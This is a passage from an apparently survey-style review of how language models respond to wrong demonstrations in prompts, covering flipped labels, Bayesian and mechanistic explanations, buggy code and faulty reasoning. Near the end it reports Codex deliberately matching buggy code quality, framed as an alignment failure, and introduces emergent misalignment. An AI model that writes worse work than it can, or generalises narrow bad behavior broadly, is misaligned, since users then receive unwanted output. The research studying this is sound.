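As with random labels, they tested every number of demonstrations that fit in the input and recorded probabilities as well as answers. Accuracy, measured against the flipped labels, rose well above guessing. But the models remained less certain than with ordinary labels, and adding demonstrations eventually stopped narrowing this gap. The models learned ordinary labels fastest, arbitrary ones such as "A" and "B" more slowly, and flipped ones most slowly.

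The measure of certainty here is entropy, which is zero when a model puts all its probability on one answer and highest when it spreads the probability evenly. For two classes the maximum is 0.69 in natural logarithms. On film reviews, flipping the labels raised the final entropy of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 by 0.52, most of the possible range, and that of the 70-billion-parameter version by only 0.17. On a four-way news topic task, however, the increase was larger for the bigger model, at 1.00 against 0.75. On subjective sentences, the increase was 0.01 for the smaller model and 0.10 for the larger. These small increases fit the finding that even small models follow flipped labels on that task, and support the idea that their prior there is weak.

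Kossen and colleagues also told the models in the prompt that the labels were flipped. This helped when there were few demonstrations but not when there were many.

In a further experiment, the rule changed partway through the prompt. One version presented correctly labelled demonstrations followed by flipped ones, another reversed this order, and a third alternated between the two. All three prompts contained equal numbers of correct and flipped labels. A learner that weighed every demonstration equally would make the same predictions in each case, but the models leaned towards whichever rule came last. When a supervisor is partly unreliable, errors late in the prompt therefore do more damage than early ones, and correct demonstrations placed just before the query can undo some of the harm.

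### Why the two studies disagree

The disagreement is partly about what counts as overriding a prior. Lu and colleagues say a model has done so when its accuracy falls below guessing, while Kossen and colleagues require it to be as certain of flipped labels as of ordinary ones. A model can meet the first standard without meeting the second. Even text-davinci-002 flipped incompletely, since it still gave the true answer on more than a fifth of the inputs, about twice as many as a perfect flip would have left. Whether a model repeats its supervisor's error depends on the answer it gives, not on how certain it is. Its remaining uncertainty matters only if someone uses it, for instance to set aside doubtful answers for review.

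The two studies conflict on small models. Kossen and colleagues found that models with 7 billion parameters changed their predictions under flipped labels, and they reject the claim that small models don't. Lu and colleagues describe the second-largest GPT-3 model, which was about the same size, as unable to flip its predictions. The LLaMA and Falcon models are newer, so the likely explanation is that they are better trained and that the size at which copying begins has fallen over time.

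The number of demonstrations matters at least as much as model size. In Krishna Kumar's results on film reviews, the Llama base model's accuracy was 79%, 83%, 66% and 37% with one, two, four and eight flipped demonstrations. An experimenter who stopped at four would have concluded that the model resists flipped labels. The symbol-tuning study used only four demonstrations per class, a quarter of the number in the main flipping test, and on average even PaLM followed the flipped labels no better than guessing. The two studies used different tasks, so the number of demonstrations may not be the only reason their results differ.

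The same trend continues with longer prompts. Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, flipped the labels of financial news in prompts with up to hundreds of examples. In later papers, Liu cites the result as evidence that many demonstrations can overcome a model's biases, while Krishna Kumar cites it as evidence that smaller models struggle even with that many. Both could be right if the number of demonstrations needed depends on the model.

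*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) repeated the financial-news test with three labels and measured the probability of the flipped one. The model eventually followed the flipped labels, but it needed many more demonstrations than it did to adopt a persona. A plateau in one model with a short input is therefore weak evidence that a newer model would plateau with a long one.

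### Small models after 2025

The strongest recent claim that small models can't be made to follow flipped labels comes from Krishna Kumar, who tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters and reported a "semantic override rate" of zero in every case. As explained earlier, that rate is zero by construction. The paper's introduction defines the rate differently, as the share of answers that are correct under the flipped mapping. By that definition, the rate would be 53% for the instruction-tuned Llama model on film reviews.

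The paper also describes the answers as incoherent because they match neither the truth nor the prompt. This cannot happen on a two-class task, where every readable answer must match one or the other. The accuracy figures in the appendix are more useful. The table below shows them for one set of film reviews and eight demonstrations. Its last column uses the earlier formula to estimate how often each model followed the flipped rule.

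| Model | Correct labels | Flipped labels | Followed the flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, base | 92% | 37% | 65% |
| Llama 8B, instruction-tuned | 93% | 47% | 53% |
| Qwen 7B | 94% | 52% | 48% |
| Llama 3B, instruction-tuned | 91% | 56% | 43% |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 92% | 61% | 37% |
| Gemma 12B, instruction-tuned | 93% | 63% | 35% |
| Gemma 1B, instruction-tuned | 84% | 67% | 25% |
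| Gemma 4B, instruction-tuned | 91% | 82% | 11% |

Only the base Llama model scored clearly below chance. For the models near 50%, the formula can't show whether they had half-learned the flip or were confused. Still, none of the eight models ignored the labels, and all were less accurate with eight flipped demonstrations than with four, so there is no sign that the effect had reached a limit. Model size doesn't predict well how much a model follows the flip. The largest Gemma model followed it more than the smallest, but the middle one followed it least.

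The same appendix contains a case of correcting. Without demonstrations, the instruction-tuned Llama model was right on only 41% of the duplicate questions. Eight demonstrations with flipped labels raised this to 72%, close to the 78% it reached with correct labels. The examples apparently helped the model recognize the task even though every label was wrong.

*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* tests flipped labels on transformers, state-space models and hybrids of the two. Transformers, the usual design for language models, can use every earlier token directly, while state-space models such as Mamba carry forward a running summary of fixed size. The study flipped the labels in both the demonstrations and the answer key on its text-classification tasks. All seven models scored better with flipped demonstrations than with no demonstrations, and the transformers gained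 most as the number of demonstrations grew.

A model can pass that comparison without learning any rule. A model that gives the true answer 70% of the time without demonstrations scores 30% against a flipped two-class key. If the flipped demonstrations only made it guess at random, its score would rise to 50%, and the study would record a 20-point gain. The continued gains with more demonstrations are better evidence of learning, but a score above chance would be more convincing.

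On some tasks, models still struggle to follow flipped labels given in a prompt. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) used a puzzle in which the model must say whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point, with "yes" and "no" swapped. Scored against the swapped labels, prompting alone did very badly, while fine-tuning did much better, especially when the training inputs contained demonstrations. A model may therefore fail to follow a reversed rule in its prompt but still learn it when fine-tuned on the same kind of labels.

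### Images and the largest models

The most recent evidence on size comes from models that take images as well as text. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen models with 2 to 235 billion parameters. In one control experiment, they shuffled the labels of 32 demonstrations for simple questions about drawn shapes. The smallest model's accuracy barely changed, from 63.7% without demonstrations to 63.4% with them, while the largest model's accuracy fell from 81.1% to 57.5%. Like the random-label results, this shows that the large model relied on the labels, but it doesn't show that the model would have adopted flipped labels.

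Their main experiment shows that the same sensitivity can be useful. The researchers edited photographs to contradict models' priors, for example by giving a peacock three legs. Without demonstrations, models often followed their prior and answered "two". Sixteen correctly labeled demonstrations, a mix of edited and ordinary pictures, raised the largest model's accuracy by 27.2 points on edited pictures and by only 2.9 on ordinary ones. The 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose by 15.1 points on edited pictures and fell by 1.6 on ordinary ones. Smaller models gained less, and their gains were less concentrated on the edited pictures.

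Here the labels corrected a wrong prior, so following the demonstrations made the answers more accurate. The ability that leads a large model to copy a mistaken supervisor also lets a reliable supervisor correct the model. Even with correct labels, though, both large models lost 6 to 7 points when counting the legs of ordinary animals, where the prior had been right.

Wang and colleagues also let some models reason in writing before answering, but this did not consistently change how much they gained from demonstrations. The smaller of two Gemma models improved, while the larger one and both Qwen models did not. Those demonstrations had correct labels, so the comparison provides little evidence on whether reasoning helps a model detect its supervisor's errors.

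Few if any published flip tests cover the leading models of 2025 and 2026 or models trained to reason at length, and the older results don't settle what such models would do. Their size and long inputs favor copying the flipped labels, while heavy instruction tuning may favor the prior. A model that reasons in writing could also write that the labels look reversed, which none of these experiments measured.

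## What happens inside a model that reads wrong labels

The experiments so far measured what models answer. They don't explain why the same model can lose little accuracy when labels are random but still follow flipped ones, or what happens to its own knowledge when it follows the flipped ones.

### Recognizing a task and learning one

Demonstrations can help a model through task recognition and task learning, two terms used in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023). In task recognition, the model uses the inputs and the set of labels to identify a familiar task, and answers from its prior. In task learning, it learns a new mapping from the input-label pairs. Given "A warm and funny film. -> negative", a model that only recognizes the task can tell that it should classify the sentiment of film reviews, and will still label the next review correctly.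 A model that also learns from the pair will pick up the incorrect link between positive reviews and the label "negative".

To separate recognition from learning, Pan and colleagues compared three kinds of prompt on 16 classification datasets. Gold labels allow both. Random labels contain no mapping to learn, so they should leave only recognition. The third kind replaced the labels with numbers, letters or symbols and gave no other hint of the task, so the model had to learn the mapping. Even a symbol can carry meaning ("0" can suggest negative), so the researchers randomly reassigned symbols to classes for every prompt.

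The experiments covered GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters. With random labels, accuracy barely changed with model size or the number of demonstrations. Even the smallest GPT-3 model scored about 10 points above guessing with eight demonstrations. With abstract labels, such as arbitrary numbers, accuracy rose steeply with model size, and only the larger models improved with more demonstrations. With 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with arbitrary numbers as with gold labels. Accuracy rose less steeply on entailment than on sentiment, presumably because a harder mapping takes more evidence to learn.

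This explains much of the early disagreement about random labels. A small model with a short prompt relies mostly on recognizing the task, so it hardly matters whether the labels are right. But random-label prompts don't test recognition alone, because a large model that can learn from pairs will also learn from random ones. That lowers its accuracy, while its better prior raises it. If accuracy stays flat as models get larger, it could be the sum of these two effects.

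Even the small models in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* learned from flipped labels, so this learning doesn't require a large model. Size may not be the only factor. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, followed task recognition and task learning through pretraining and found that the two abilities compete. The stronger the competition, the worse the model did at in-context learning.

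Pan and colleagues concede that task learning might be an advanced form of recognition, in which the model matches the pattern in the prompt to something from pretraining. An older theory explains all in-context learning as this kind of matching.

### A learner that weighs two tasks

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from the fact that documents are coherent. A short biography tends to run from name to nationality to occupation, so a model has to infer what kind of text it is reading to predict the next word well. They call this hidden theme a concept. A prompt that lists names with nationalities also has a concept, which the model can infer in the same way. To answer, the model averages over all concepts, weighting each by how plausible the prompt makes it.

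They proved that, under strong assumptions, such a model gives the best possible answer once it has enough demonstrations. The model must have fitted its pretraining data exactly, the prompt's concept must be among those in the data, and each demonstration must carry enough evidence to outweigh the unnatural transitions between demonstrations. They also trained small networks on artificial text with five concepts. In-context learning appeared and improved with more and longer demonstrations. It failed when the training text had only one concept or when the prompts used concepts absent from that text.

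For flipped labels, this means that a model can follow the reversed rule only if pretraining gave that rule some probability, however small. *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (2026) writes the comparison between two tasks as a ratio of probabilities. Leaving out the parts of the prompt that favor neither task, it becomes

$$\frac{P(\text{reversed}\mid\text{prompt})}{P(\text{ordinary}\mid\text{prompt})}=\frac{P(\text{reversed})}{P(\text{ordinary})}\times\prod_{i}\frac{P(\text{label}_i\mid\text{input}_i,\text{reversed})}{P(\text{label}_i\mid\text{input}_i,\text{ordinary})}.$$

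The first factor on the right is the prior odds. Each demonstration then multiplies those odds by how many times more likely its label is under one task than under the other.

To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose a model initially favors ordinary sentiment labelling over the reversed version by a million to one, and that under either task a label fits the task's rule with probability 0.95. A flipped label then has probability 0.95 under the reversed task and 0.05 under the ordinary one, so each flipped label multiplies the odds of the reversed task by 19, and each correct label divides them by 19.

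| Demonstrations | Net evidence from the labels | Resulting odds |
|---|---|---|
| 4, all flipped | 130,000 to 1 for reversed | 8 to 1 for ordinary |
| 5, all flipped | 2.5 million to 1 for reversed | 2.5 to 1 for reversed |
| 16, of which 4 flipped | 17 billion to 1 for ordinary | 17 quadrillion to 1 for ordinary |
| 16, of which 11 flipped | 47 million to 1 for reversed | 47 to 1 for reversed |
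| 16, all flipped | about $3\times10^{20}$ to 1 for reversed | about $3\times10^{14}$ to 1 for reversed |

A Bayesian learner that starts with million-to-one odds in favor of the ordinary task can be won over to the flipped task by four flipped labels. If labels fit their task with probability 0.99, each flip multiplies the odds of the flipped task by 99, so three flips fall just short. But if only four labels in a prompt of 16 are wrong, the 12 correct ones outweigh them, and the learner becomes more certain of the ordinary task than it was before. The same learner can therefore follow consistent flips and withstand a minority of scattered errors.

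The reversal wins once flipped labels outnumber correct ones by at least five, which takes 11 of 16 demonstrations or 19 of 32. The share of flipped labels needed therefore falls towards half as prompts get longer. Random labels on a balanced two-class task are right about half the time, so their evidence roughly cancels and the prior determines the outcome, much as Min and colleagues found in 2022.

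The example allows only two tasks, so it can't explain Kossen and colleagues' finding that more random labels do more harm. To explain it, the learner needs a third possibility, that the labels have nothing to do with the inputs. Every two-class label then has a probability of 0.5. When one label of a pair is right and the other wrong, this explanation makes the pair about five times as likely as the ordinary task does, so its odds relative to the ordinary task grow as the prompt gains more such pairs. If the supervisor made systematic errors, the learner would also have to consider the supervisor's own rule.

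### How closely real models fit this picture

A learner like the one in the example would hold its accuracy and then collapse. Real models often decline more gradually as the share of wrong labels grows, and they usually need more than five flipped demonstrations. Eric Bigelow, Daniel Wurgaft and colleagues account for the second difference in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They keep the idea of adding evidence to a prior but let each further demonstration count for less:

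$$\log(\text{odds}) = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}.$$

$b$ is the prior, $N$ the number of demonstrations, $\gamma$ the weight of the evidence and $\alpha$ the rate at which the evidence weakens. With the prior and the factor of 19 from the example, the tipping point falls between four and five flipped labels when $\alpha=0$, and after 22 when $\alpha=0.5$.

The researchers fitted this formula to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. On financial news with flipped labels, the formula's predictions for held-out data correlated at 0.96 with the model's actual probabilities. They also added a vector to the model's internal activations, which shifted the log odds roughly in proportion to the vector's strength, as if it had changed the prior, until the vector became so strong that the model's answers broke down. In tests where the demonstrations showed a persona instead of flipped labels, the 70-billion-parameter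 Llama switched to the persona after a few examples, while the smaller models often needed more.

Other learning processes also produce S-shaped curves, so a close fit to one is weaker evidence for Bayesian inference than it may seem. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) fits a similar formula to examine whether a model is inferring a hidden structure or copying recent tokens. Also, every demonstration in Bigelow and colleagues' prompts pointed to the same target, so their fit does not test the other half of the worked example, in which correct labels outweigh a minority of wrong ones.

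The order of the demonstrations is a harder problem for the Bayesian account, which is at best an approximate description of real models. The learner in the example multiplies its evidence together, so it reaches the same result in any order, but Kossen and colleagues found that models lean towards whichever rule came last. When the order of the data carries no information, a Bayesian learner's current prediction must also equal the average of the predictions it expects to make after seeing one more example. *AutoElicit* (2024) reports research that found language models violating this property. *BED-LLM* (2025), which uses models to gather information by asking questions, also found that their beliefs often became inconsistent with answers already in the prompt.

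### Why a larger model may take in more noise

The Bayesian account doesn't explain why a larger model would have a weaker prior or weigh the evidence more heavily. In *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, Zhenmei Shi and colleagues propose a theoretical explanation in which a small model has room only for the most important features of its input, while a large one also tracks minor features and picks up the noise that comes with them.

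They prove this for two very simple networks. The first has a single attention layer, the part of a transformer that lets one position in the text draw on others. Its task is to predict a number that depends linearly on the input, from demonstrations whose labels contain random errors. The model's "size" is the number $r$ of independent directions in the input that it can use, and the best small model keeps the directions along which inputs vary most. If the true rule depends only on those, a larger model with $r'$ directions gains nothing from the extra ones, and its additional squared error is about

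$$\frac{r'-r}{M}\,(S+\sigma^2),$$

where $M$ is the number of demonstrations, $S$ the strength of the true signal and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the label noise. With 16 demonstrations, $S=\sigma^2=1$ and eight surplus directions, the additional error is 1, as large as the variance of the correct labels themselves. When the rule does depend on minor features, the larger model gains by including them, so size brings a trade-off and not a pure loss.

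The second network classifies inputs by whether two hidden features agree. Its size is measured by its number of attention heads, units that each draw on earlier text differently. If the small network covers two important features and the large one covers all eight, the small one lets through half as much noise. This result concerns noise in the inputs, not in the labels.

Shi and colleagues support the theory with tests of Llama models under flipped labels, but flipped labels differ from the noise in their proofs. In the first network, the prediction is proportional to the labels in the prompt, so reversing the sign of every label reverses the prediction, however small the network. The theory thus implies that small models follow a complete flip as closely as large ones do, but in the experiments small models tended to keep to their prior. The proof includes no such prior, since it assumes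 the true rule is equally likely to point in either direction. The theory may explain why scattered errors disturb large models more, but not why large models stop using the ordinary meaning of "positive".

Shi and colleagues tested the main idea more directly by attaching an irrelevant sentence to each film review and measuring how strongly the label attended to each part in the final layer. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 attended mainly to the review, while the 70-billion-parameter version attended to both. This matches the theory's prediction, though the result comes from one pair of models.

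### Reading the answer before the last layer

These theories relate a model's prompt to its answer without describing the steps in between. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) examined those steps. They suspected that a model given wrong labels still works out the right answer before imitating the wrong labels.

A transformer processes text in layers. At each position it holds a list of numbers, called the hidden state, and each layer adds its output to those numbers. After the last layer, a final step turns the hidden state into a score for each possible next token. Early decoding, also known as the logit lens, applies this step to the hidden state of an earlier layer. It shows which answer the model would give if it stopped at that layer, and requires no extra training.

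Halawi and colleagues tested 11 models with up to 20 billion parameters on 14 classification datasets. They replaced each class's label with one fixed false label, as in a flip. With 40 demonstrations, these labels lowered GPT-J's accuracy by 28 points, compared with 15 for random labels and 12 when half the labels were wrong. On tasks with more than two classes, GPT-J increasingly chose the false label that the prompt had assigned, so it was copying the prompt's labels rather than just making random errors.

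In the early layers, correct and wrong demonstrations led to about the same accuracy. Past a certain depth, accuracy kept rising with correct labels but began to fall with wrong ones. In GPT-J, this split came between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. The researchers then removed either everything after a chosen layer near or beyond the split, or only the attention heads there. The table gives the average accuracy, with standard errors of about 1.5 points.

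| Model | Labels in the prompt | Full model | Late layers removed | Only late attention heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | wrong | 37% | 48% | 48% |
| GPT-J | correct | 66% | 64% | 64% |
| GPT-2 XL | wrong | 42% | 45% | 46% |
| GPT-2 XL | correct | 54% | 54% | 54% |
| GPT-NeoX | wrong | 45% | 46% | 44% |
| GPT-NeoX | correct | 62% | 62% | 61% |

In GPT-J, the late attention heads account for nearly all of the accuracy loss that stopping at a middle layer can undo. But stopping early recovers only about a third of the accuracy lost to wrong labels, and in GPT-NeoX the change is within the margin of error. So the middle layers are more accurate than the last layer on average, but they are still often wrong.

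### The heads that copy

To find the responsible heads, Halawi and colleagues next looked for ones that attend to the labels of earlier demonstrations, especially those whose inputs belong to the same class as the query. In their toy task, the prompt labels vegetables as "sport". When the query is "beet", such a head attends to the labels after "tomato", "garlic" and "kale", which are all "sport", and raises the score of that word. The researchers call these "false induction heads", after the induction heads identified in earlier work, which copy whatever followed a previous occurrence of the same text.

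They picked the five heads in GPT-J (about 1% of the total) that best fitted this description on the toy task, and set their output to zero. Across the 14 real datasets, this closed an average of 38.9% of the accuracy gap between correct and wrong demonstrations, and accuracy fell little when the labels were correct. Removing five random heads did almost nothing. When only half the labels were wrong, the method closed only about 15% of the gap. Real supervisors are closer to that case than to one where every label is wrong.

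When Halawi and colleagues replaced "positive" and "negative" with the meaningless labels "A" and "B", stopping early no longer gave better answers than guessing. Only the demonstrations define what "A" stands for, so this result suggests that the middle layers hold the model's prior and the later layers add information from the prompt. If so, cutting off the late layers would discard a deliberate redefinition of the labels as readily as a supervisor's mistakes, so it is not a way to detect those mistakes.

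Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, looked for the two abilities Pan and colleagues described in six newer models with 3 to 34 billion parameters. They called a head a recognition head if its output makes the task's labels as a group more likely, and a learning head if its output separates the right label from the others. Removing the top 3% of recognition heads cut the share of answers that were valid labels from nearly 100% to about 20%. Removing the top learning heads left most answers valid but lowered accuracy by about 30%. With flipped demonstrations, removing learning heads raised accuracy, which makes sense if those heads were making the wrong label more likely.

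Halawi and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both find that a small share of the heads accounts for much of the effect, but they locate them differently. Halawi and colleagues place the harmful copying in late layers, whereas Yang and colleagues find that their learning heads come earlier than their recognition heads, and that most induction heads are recognition heads. The difference is partly due to definitions. A head that attends to the demonstrated labels can promote all of those labels or favor one, and the two groups measure different mixtures of these effects.

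### When every demonstration has the same label

In the fixation study from May 2026, Liu tested an extreme case of label copying by giving models eight demonstrations that all had the same label, such as "cat", and then a description of a dog. None of the six base models got more than 12% of these queries right, and four got none right. With balanced labels, accuracy ranged from 51% to 86%. Liu tried doubling the demonstrations to 16 on one model, and it did not help.

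To find where this happens, Liu used activation patching. The experimenter runs the model on two prompts with the same query, one with identical labels and one with balanced labels. In the identical-label run, the experimenter replaces the output of one part of the model with that part's output from the balanced-label run. If the answer changes to the one the model gave with balanced labels, that part carries the information that made the difference.

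In Pythia, a model with a billion parameters, replacing the attention output of three of the 16 layers raised the average probability of "dog" from 0.05 to 0.43, almost the 0.44 it had with balanced labels. Replacing the output of four of the 128 heads recovered 88% of the difference. Switching off leading heads didn't remove the fixation, and it also harmed the model's answers to balanced prompts. Evidently, the heads pass on demonstrated labels in general, and other heads can take over when these are switched off. Even restoring the balanced-label behavior would not make Pythia accurate, because it got only 56% of the dog queries right with balanced labels in Liu's main comparison.

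Under early decoding, layers 9 to 11 of a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model favored "dog" over "cat" on nearly 100% of the dog queries, even when every demonstration was labelled "cat". By layer 14, the figure had fallen to zero. Liu concludes that the model computes the right answer and then overrides it.

Two details weaken that conclusion. Even with balanced labels, and so no misleading majority, accuracy fell from nearly 100% in the middle layers to 49% at the end. Liu also scored only queries whose answer was "dog", so a middle layer that favoured "dog" whatever the description would score 100% in both conditions. Early decoding of cat queries under the same prompts would show whether the middle layers distinguish the two animals.

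### Does fixation refute the Bayesian account?

Liu argues that these results are inconsistent with the account of Xie and colleagues, but acknowledges that the collapse itself is consistent with it, because eight identical labels are good evidence for a task whose answer is always "cat". The sudden drop in one Qwen model when the last "dog" label disappeared from the prompt is also consistent with that account. A single "dog" label almost rules out a task whose answer is always "cat", so a Bayesian learner would also change sharply when the last one disappeared.

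The strength of the evidence for a constant answer depends on the descriptions, and Liu doesn't state whether they fitted the shared label. If they described dogs, each "cat" label contradicts the ordinary task and, with the earlier numbers, multiplies the odds for the constant task by 19. If they described cats, both tasks explain the labels equally well, and the only hint of a constant task is that eight cats in a row would have a 1-in-256 chance if dogs were equally likely.

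Liu relies more on the prompts labelled with a mixture of five nonsense words. These labels match no concept from pretraining, so in Liu's view the model should be uncertain and return to ordinary answers. Instead, the model gave "dog" almost no probability and the five words together 42% to 67%. But the theorem of Xie and colleagues covers only prompts whose concept occurred in pretraining, so it doesn't apply here. A learner that considers the possibility that "the answers are words from this list" would also give "dog" almost no probability.

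Liu's explanation that models treat the demonstrated labels as a complete list of permitted answers is too strict. A third or more of the probability went to words outside the nonsense list. In the test with four animals, two of the three models chose "dog" on nearly half of the dog queries even when no demonstration had that label.

Liu's last argument is that a Bayesian calculation would not reach the right answer in one layer and then discard it in a later one. But Xie and colleagues' account describes how answers depend on prompts, not the order of the steps a network takes to compute them. In Bigelow and colleagues' formula, the log odds are the sum of the prior and the evidence from the demonstrations. A network that added the prior first and the evidence later would favor the right answer halfway through its layers and the demonstrated one at the end.

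Liu briefly reports a result that is harder to reconcile with the simple version of the account. Replacing one of the eight demonstrations with a correctly labeled one that had the other label raised accuracy from 0% to 100% when the replacement came just before the query, but had no effect when it came first. Both prompts contain the same evidence, so a Bayesian learner could treat them this differently only if it expected the task to change partway through the prompt.

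## Wrong demonstrations of reasoning, code and conduct

Unlike a one-word label, a program or a worked solution can be mostly right and still fail. The first test of wrong demonstrations of this longer kind used computer code and was published in 2021, before the work on random labels.

### Buggy code in the prompt

Codex is a GPT model, with up to 12 billion parameters, that OpenAI fine-tuned on public code from GitHub. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) examined whether bugs in the prompt would lead it to write more bugs. Codex wrote short functions from descriptions, and the researchers ran tests to check whether each function worked. For 30 of the problems, they wrote a solution with a subtle bug. They then gave Codex 158 problems, each preceded by three solved problems whose solutions were either all correct or all buggy.

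The bugs were typical of real code, such as counting one step too far. One function was supposed to list the planets orbiting between two given planets. The buggy version works for Mercury and Uranus but returns nothing for Earth and Mercury, because it works only when the planet nearer the sun is given first.

Codex wrote worse code when prompted with buggy solutions than with correct ones, and the gap grew with model size. Instructing the model in a comment to write correct code even if the earlier code contained bugs helped only a little.

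Chen and colleagues called this an alignment failure rather than a lack of skill. They define a model as misaligned with a user's intent if it produces something the user doesn't want even though it can produce what the user does want and can tell the two situations apart. Codex wrote better code after correct examples, which shows that it had the skill. The evidence that it could tell the situations apart is weaker, because the researchers assumed that a little fine-tuning would teach it to recognize a request for correct code. They also considered whether Codex did worse simply because buggy prompts were unfamiliar, but thought this unlikely because such bugs are common on GitHub. Codex learned to continue code as the original programmer would have, and since careless programmers tend to keep making mistakes, it tends to follow buggy code with more bugs.

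A model that solves 5% of the problems can lose at most 5 percentage points, while a better model can lose more, so the growing gap doesn't by itself show that larger models are more easily misled. A large model may also write better code after buggy examples than a small one does after correct examples.

The trend resembles the later finding that larger models follow flipped labels more readily. But unlike flipped labels, the bugs in the Codex prompts followed no single rule, and Codex usually could not have repeated them in the new problem, so it seems to have matched the general quality of the code instead. *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases* (2022) also found that Codex adjusts its output towards "anchors" in the prompt. In psychology, an anchor is a starting point that pulls people's estimates towards it.

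### False steps and false answers

In chain-of-thought prompting, each demonstration includes written reasoning before the answer. Several early studies found that invalid reasoning in these demonstrations did little harm, much as Min and colleagues had found for random labels. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought*, tested whether this still holds with up to 40 faulty demonstrations. They corrupted the steps and the answers separately, as in this made-up example about someone who has 4 marbles and buys 3 more:

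| Demonstration | Step | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4 + 3 = 7 | 7 |
| False step | 4 − 3 = 7 | 7 |
| False answer | 4 + 3 = 7 | 52 |

The tasks were school-level maths problems, questions about calendar dates, and questions about whether a coin is still heads up after a series of flips. For false answers, the researchers used random numbers and dates, and swapped "yes" and "no" in the coin-flip task. For false steps, they swapped the arithmetic operators, shifted the dates by 30 days or negated the verbs.

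With four or five demonstrations, neither false steps nor false answers made much difference. With 40, either error cut accuracy on the maths and date problems by about half. In the coin-flip task, false answers caused the sharpest decline of all, while false steps had little effect.

The false answers in the coin-flip task are flipped labels, and Yang and colleagues report that even a model with 8 billion parameters learned to follow them. A model can learn from random numbers only that the answer need not follow from the reasoning. False steps may do little harm on coin flips because there are only two possible answers, so the model can connect questions to answers without the steps.

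Yang and colleagues present their findings as a challenge to the earlier studies, but their results with four or five demonstrations agree with those studies. The number of demonstrations therefore seems to explain most of the difference. The largest model they tested has 32 billion parameters, so the results don't show how much faulty reasoning would affect today's leading models.

Yang and colleagues also recorded the probability the model gave to each token it wrote. These probabilities fluctuated more after faulty demonstrations, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the model had detected the errors. This is weak evidence because it comes from a case study, and an inconsistent prompt could make the probabilities fluctuate even if the model had detected nothing.

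### Correct demonstrations that lower accuracy

Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, often do worse with worked examples than without them. *From Harm to Help* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek tests its reasoning models without examples for this reason, and that OpenAI advises against using chain-of-thought prompts with its own.

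One possible explanation is that the usual examples date from weaker models and are worse than what a reasoning model would write. To test this, Wang and colleagues used long, high-quality solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 as examples, choosing those whose problems were most similar to the one being solved. Accuracy still fell in all five models, which had up to 32 billion parameters. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, one example lowered accuracy by about 6% to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, three examples lowered it by 4% to 8%. AIME has only 30 problems, so its individual figures are noisy, but accuracy fell on both tests.

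Wang and colleagues identify two causes. A model may treat a similar problem as the same one and copy its steps, or it may fail to carry over the strategy that would have helped. Their main illustration of copying is not entirely convincing, because the statement the model copied was correct, though the model didn't justify it. The demonstration splits the digits 1 to 8 into two groups that each add up to about 18, and the model reused this figure in a problem about divisibility by 22. A number that uses each of these digits once can be divisible by 11 only if the two groups each add up to 18.

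In another test, the researchers let the model write its reasoning with the example in view, then removed the example before the model answered. This recovered only some of the lost accuracy, which suggests that much of the harm happens during the reasoning. A better method had the model extract a general lesson from the example and then solve the problem without seeing the example's solution. This raised GPT-4.1's score on AIME to 48%, from 34% without examples. The examples therefore contained useful information that the models could not use when they simply read them.

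Given these results, wrong demonstrations should be compared with correct ones of the same length and kind to measure the harm they do. If a reasoning model does worse with wrong demonstrations than with none, the errors may not be the cause, because correct demonstrations might have lowered its score too.

Correct demonstrations can lower accuracy even in simple classification. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) edited sentences to change their sentiment and updated the labels to match. For example, they changed "I can say" to "I can't say" in a sentence calling a film wonderful, and changed its label from positive to negative. When all 32 demonstrations were edited this way, accuracy on ordinary sentences fell from 96.4% to 56.9% for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, and from 98.2% to 66.0% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model.

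To a model that relies only on the word "wonderful", these correct demonstrations look flipped because they pair a positive word with a negative label. The same is true of "A wonderful cure for insomnia" in the opening example of film reviews. Qiu and colleagues similarly suggest that the model learns the reversal as part of the rule and applies it to ordinary sentences. Replacing the inputs with neutral facts, such as "The sun rises in the east", did much less damage, so failure to identify the task does not fully explain the effect.

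Model size had the opposite effect here to that in the Codex and flipped-label tests. Smaller models generally lost more accuracy, and the largest Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 models were almost unaffected. The pattern was similar on logic problems, where the researchers added distracting facts and shuffled the premises but left the reasoning and answers correct. On the hard problems, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 57.8% to 51.9%, while the 27-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model fell only from 87.1% to 86.6%. Larger models are evidently better at identifying what a correct demonstration has in common with the query, so a model can be more sensitive to wrong labels and still be less affected by unusual inputs.

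### Narrow bad advice and broad bad behavior

Demonstrations can also show a model how to behave. In emergent misalignment, a model that has learned one narrow kind of bad behavior starts behaving badly on unrelated questions. Researchers first saw this after fine-tuning, but examples in a prompt can cause it too.

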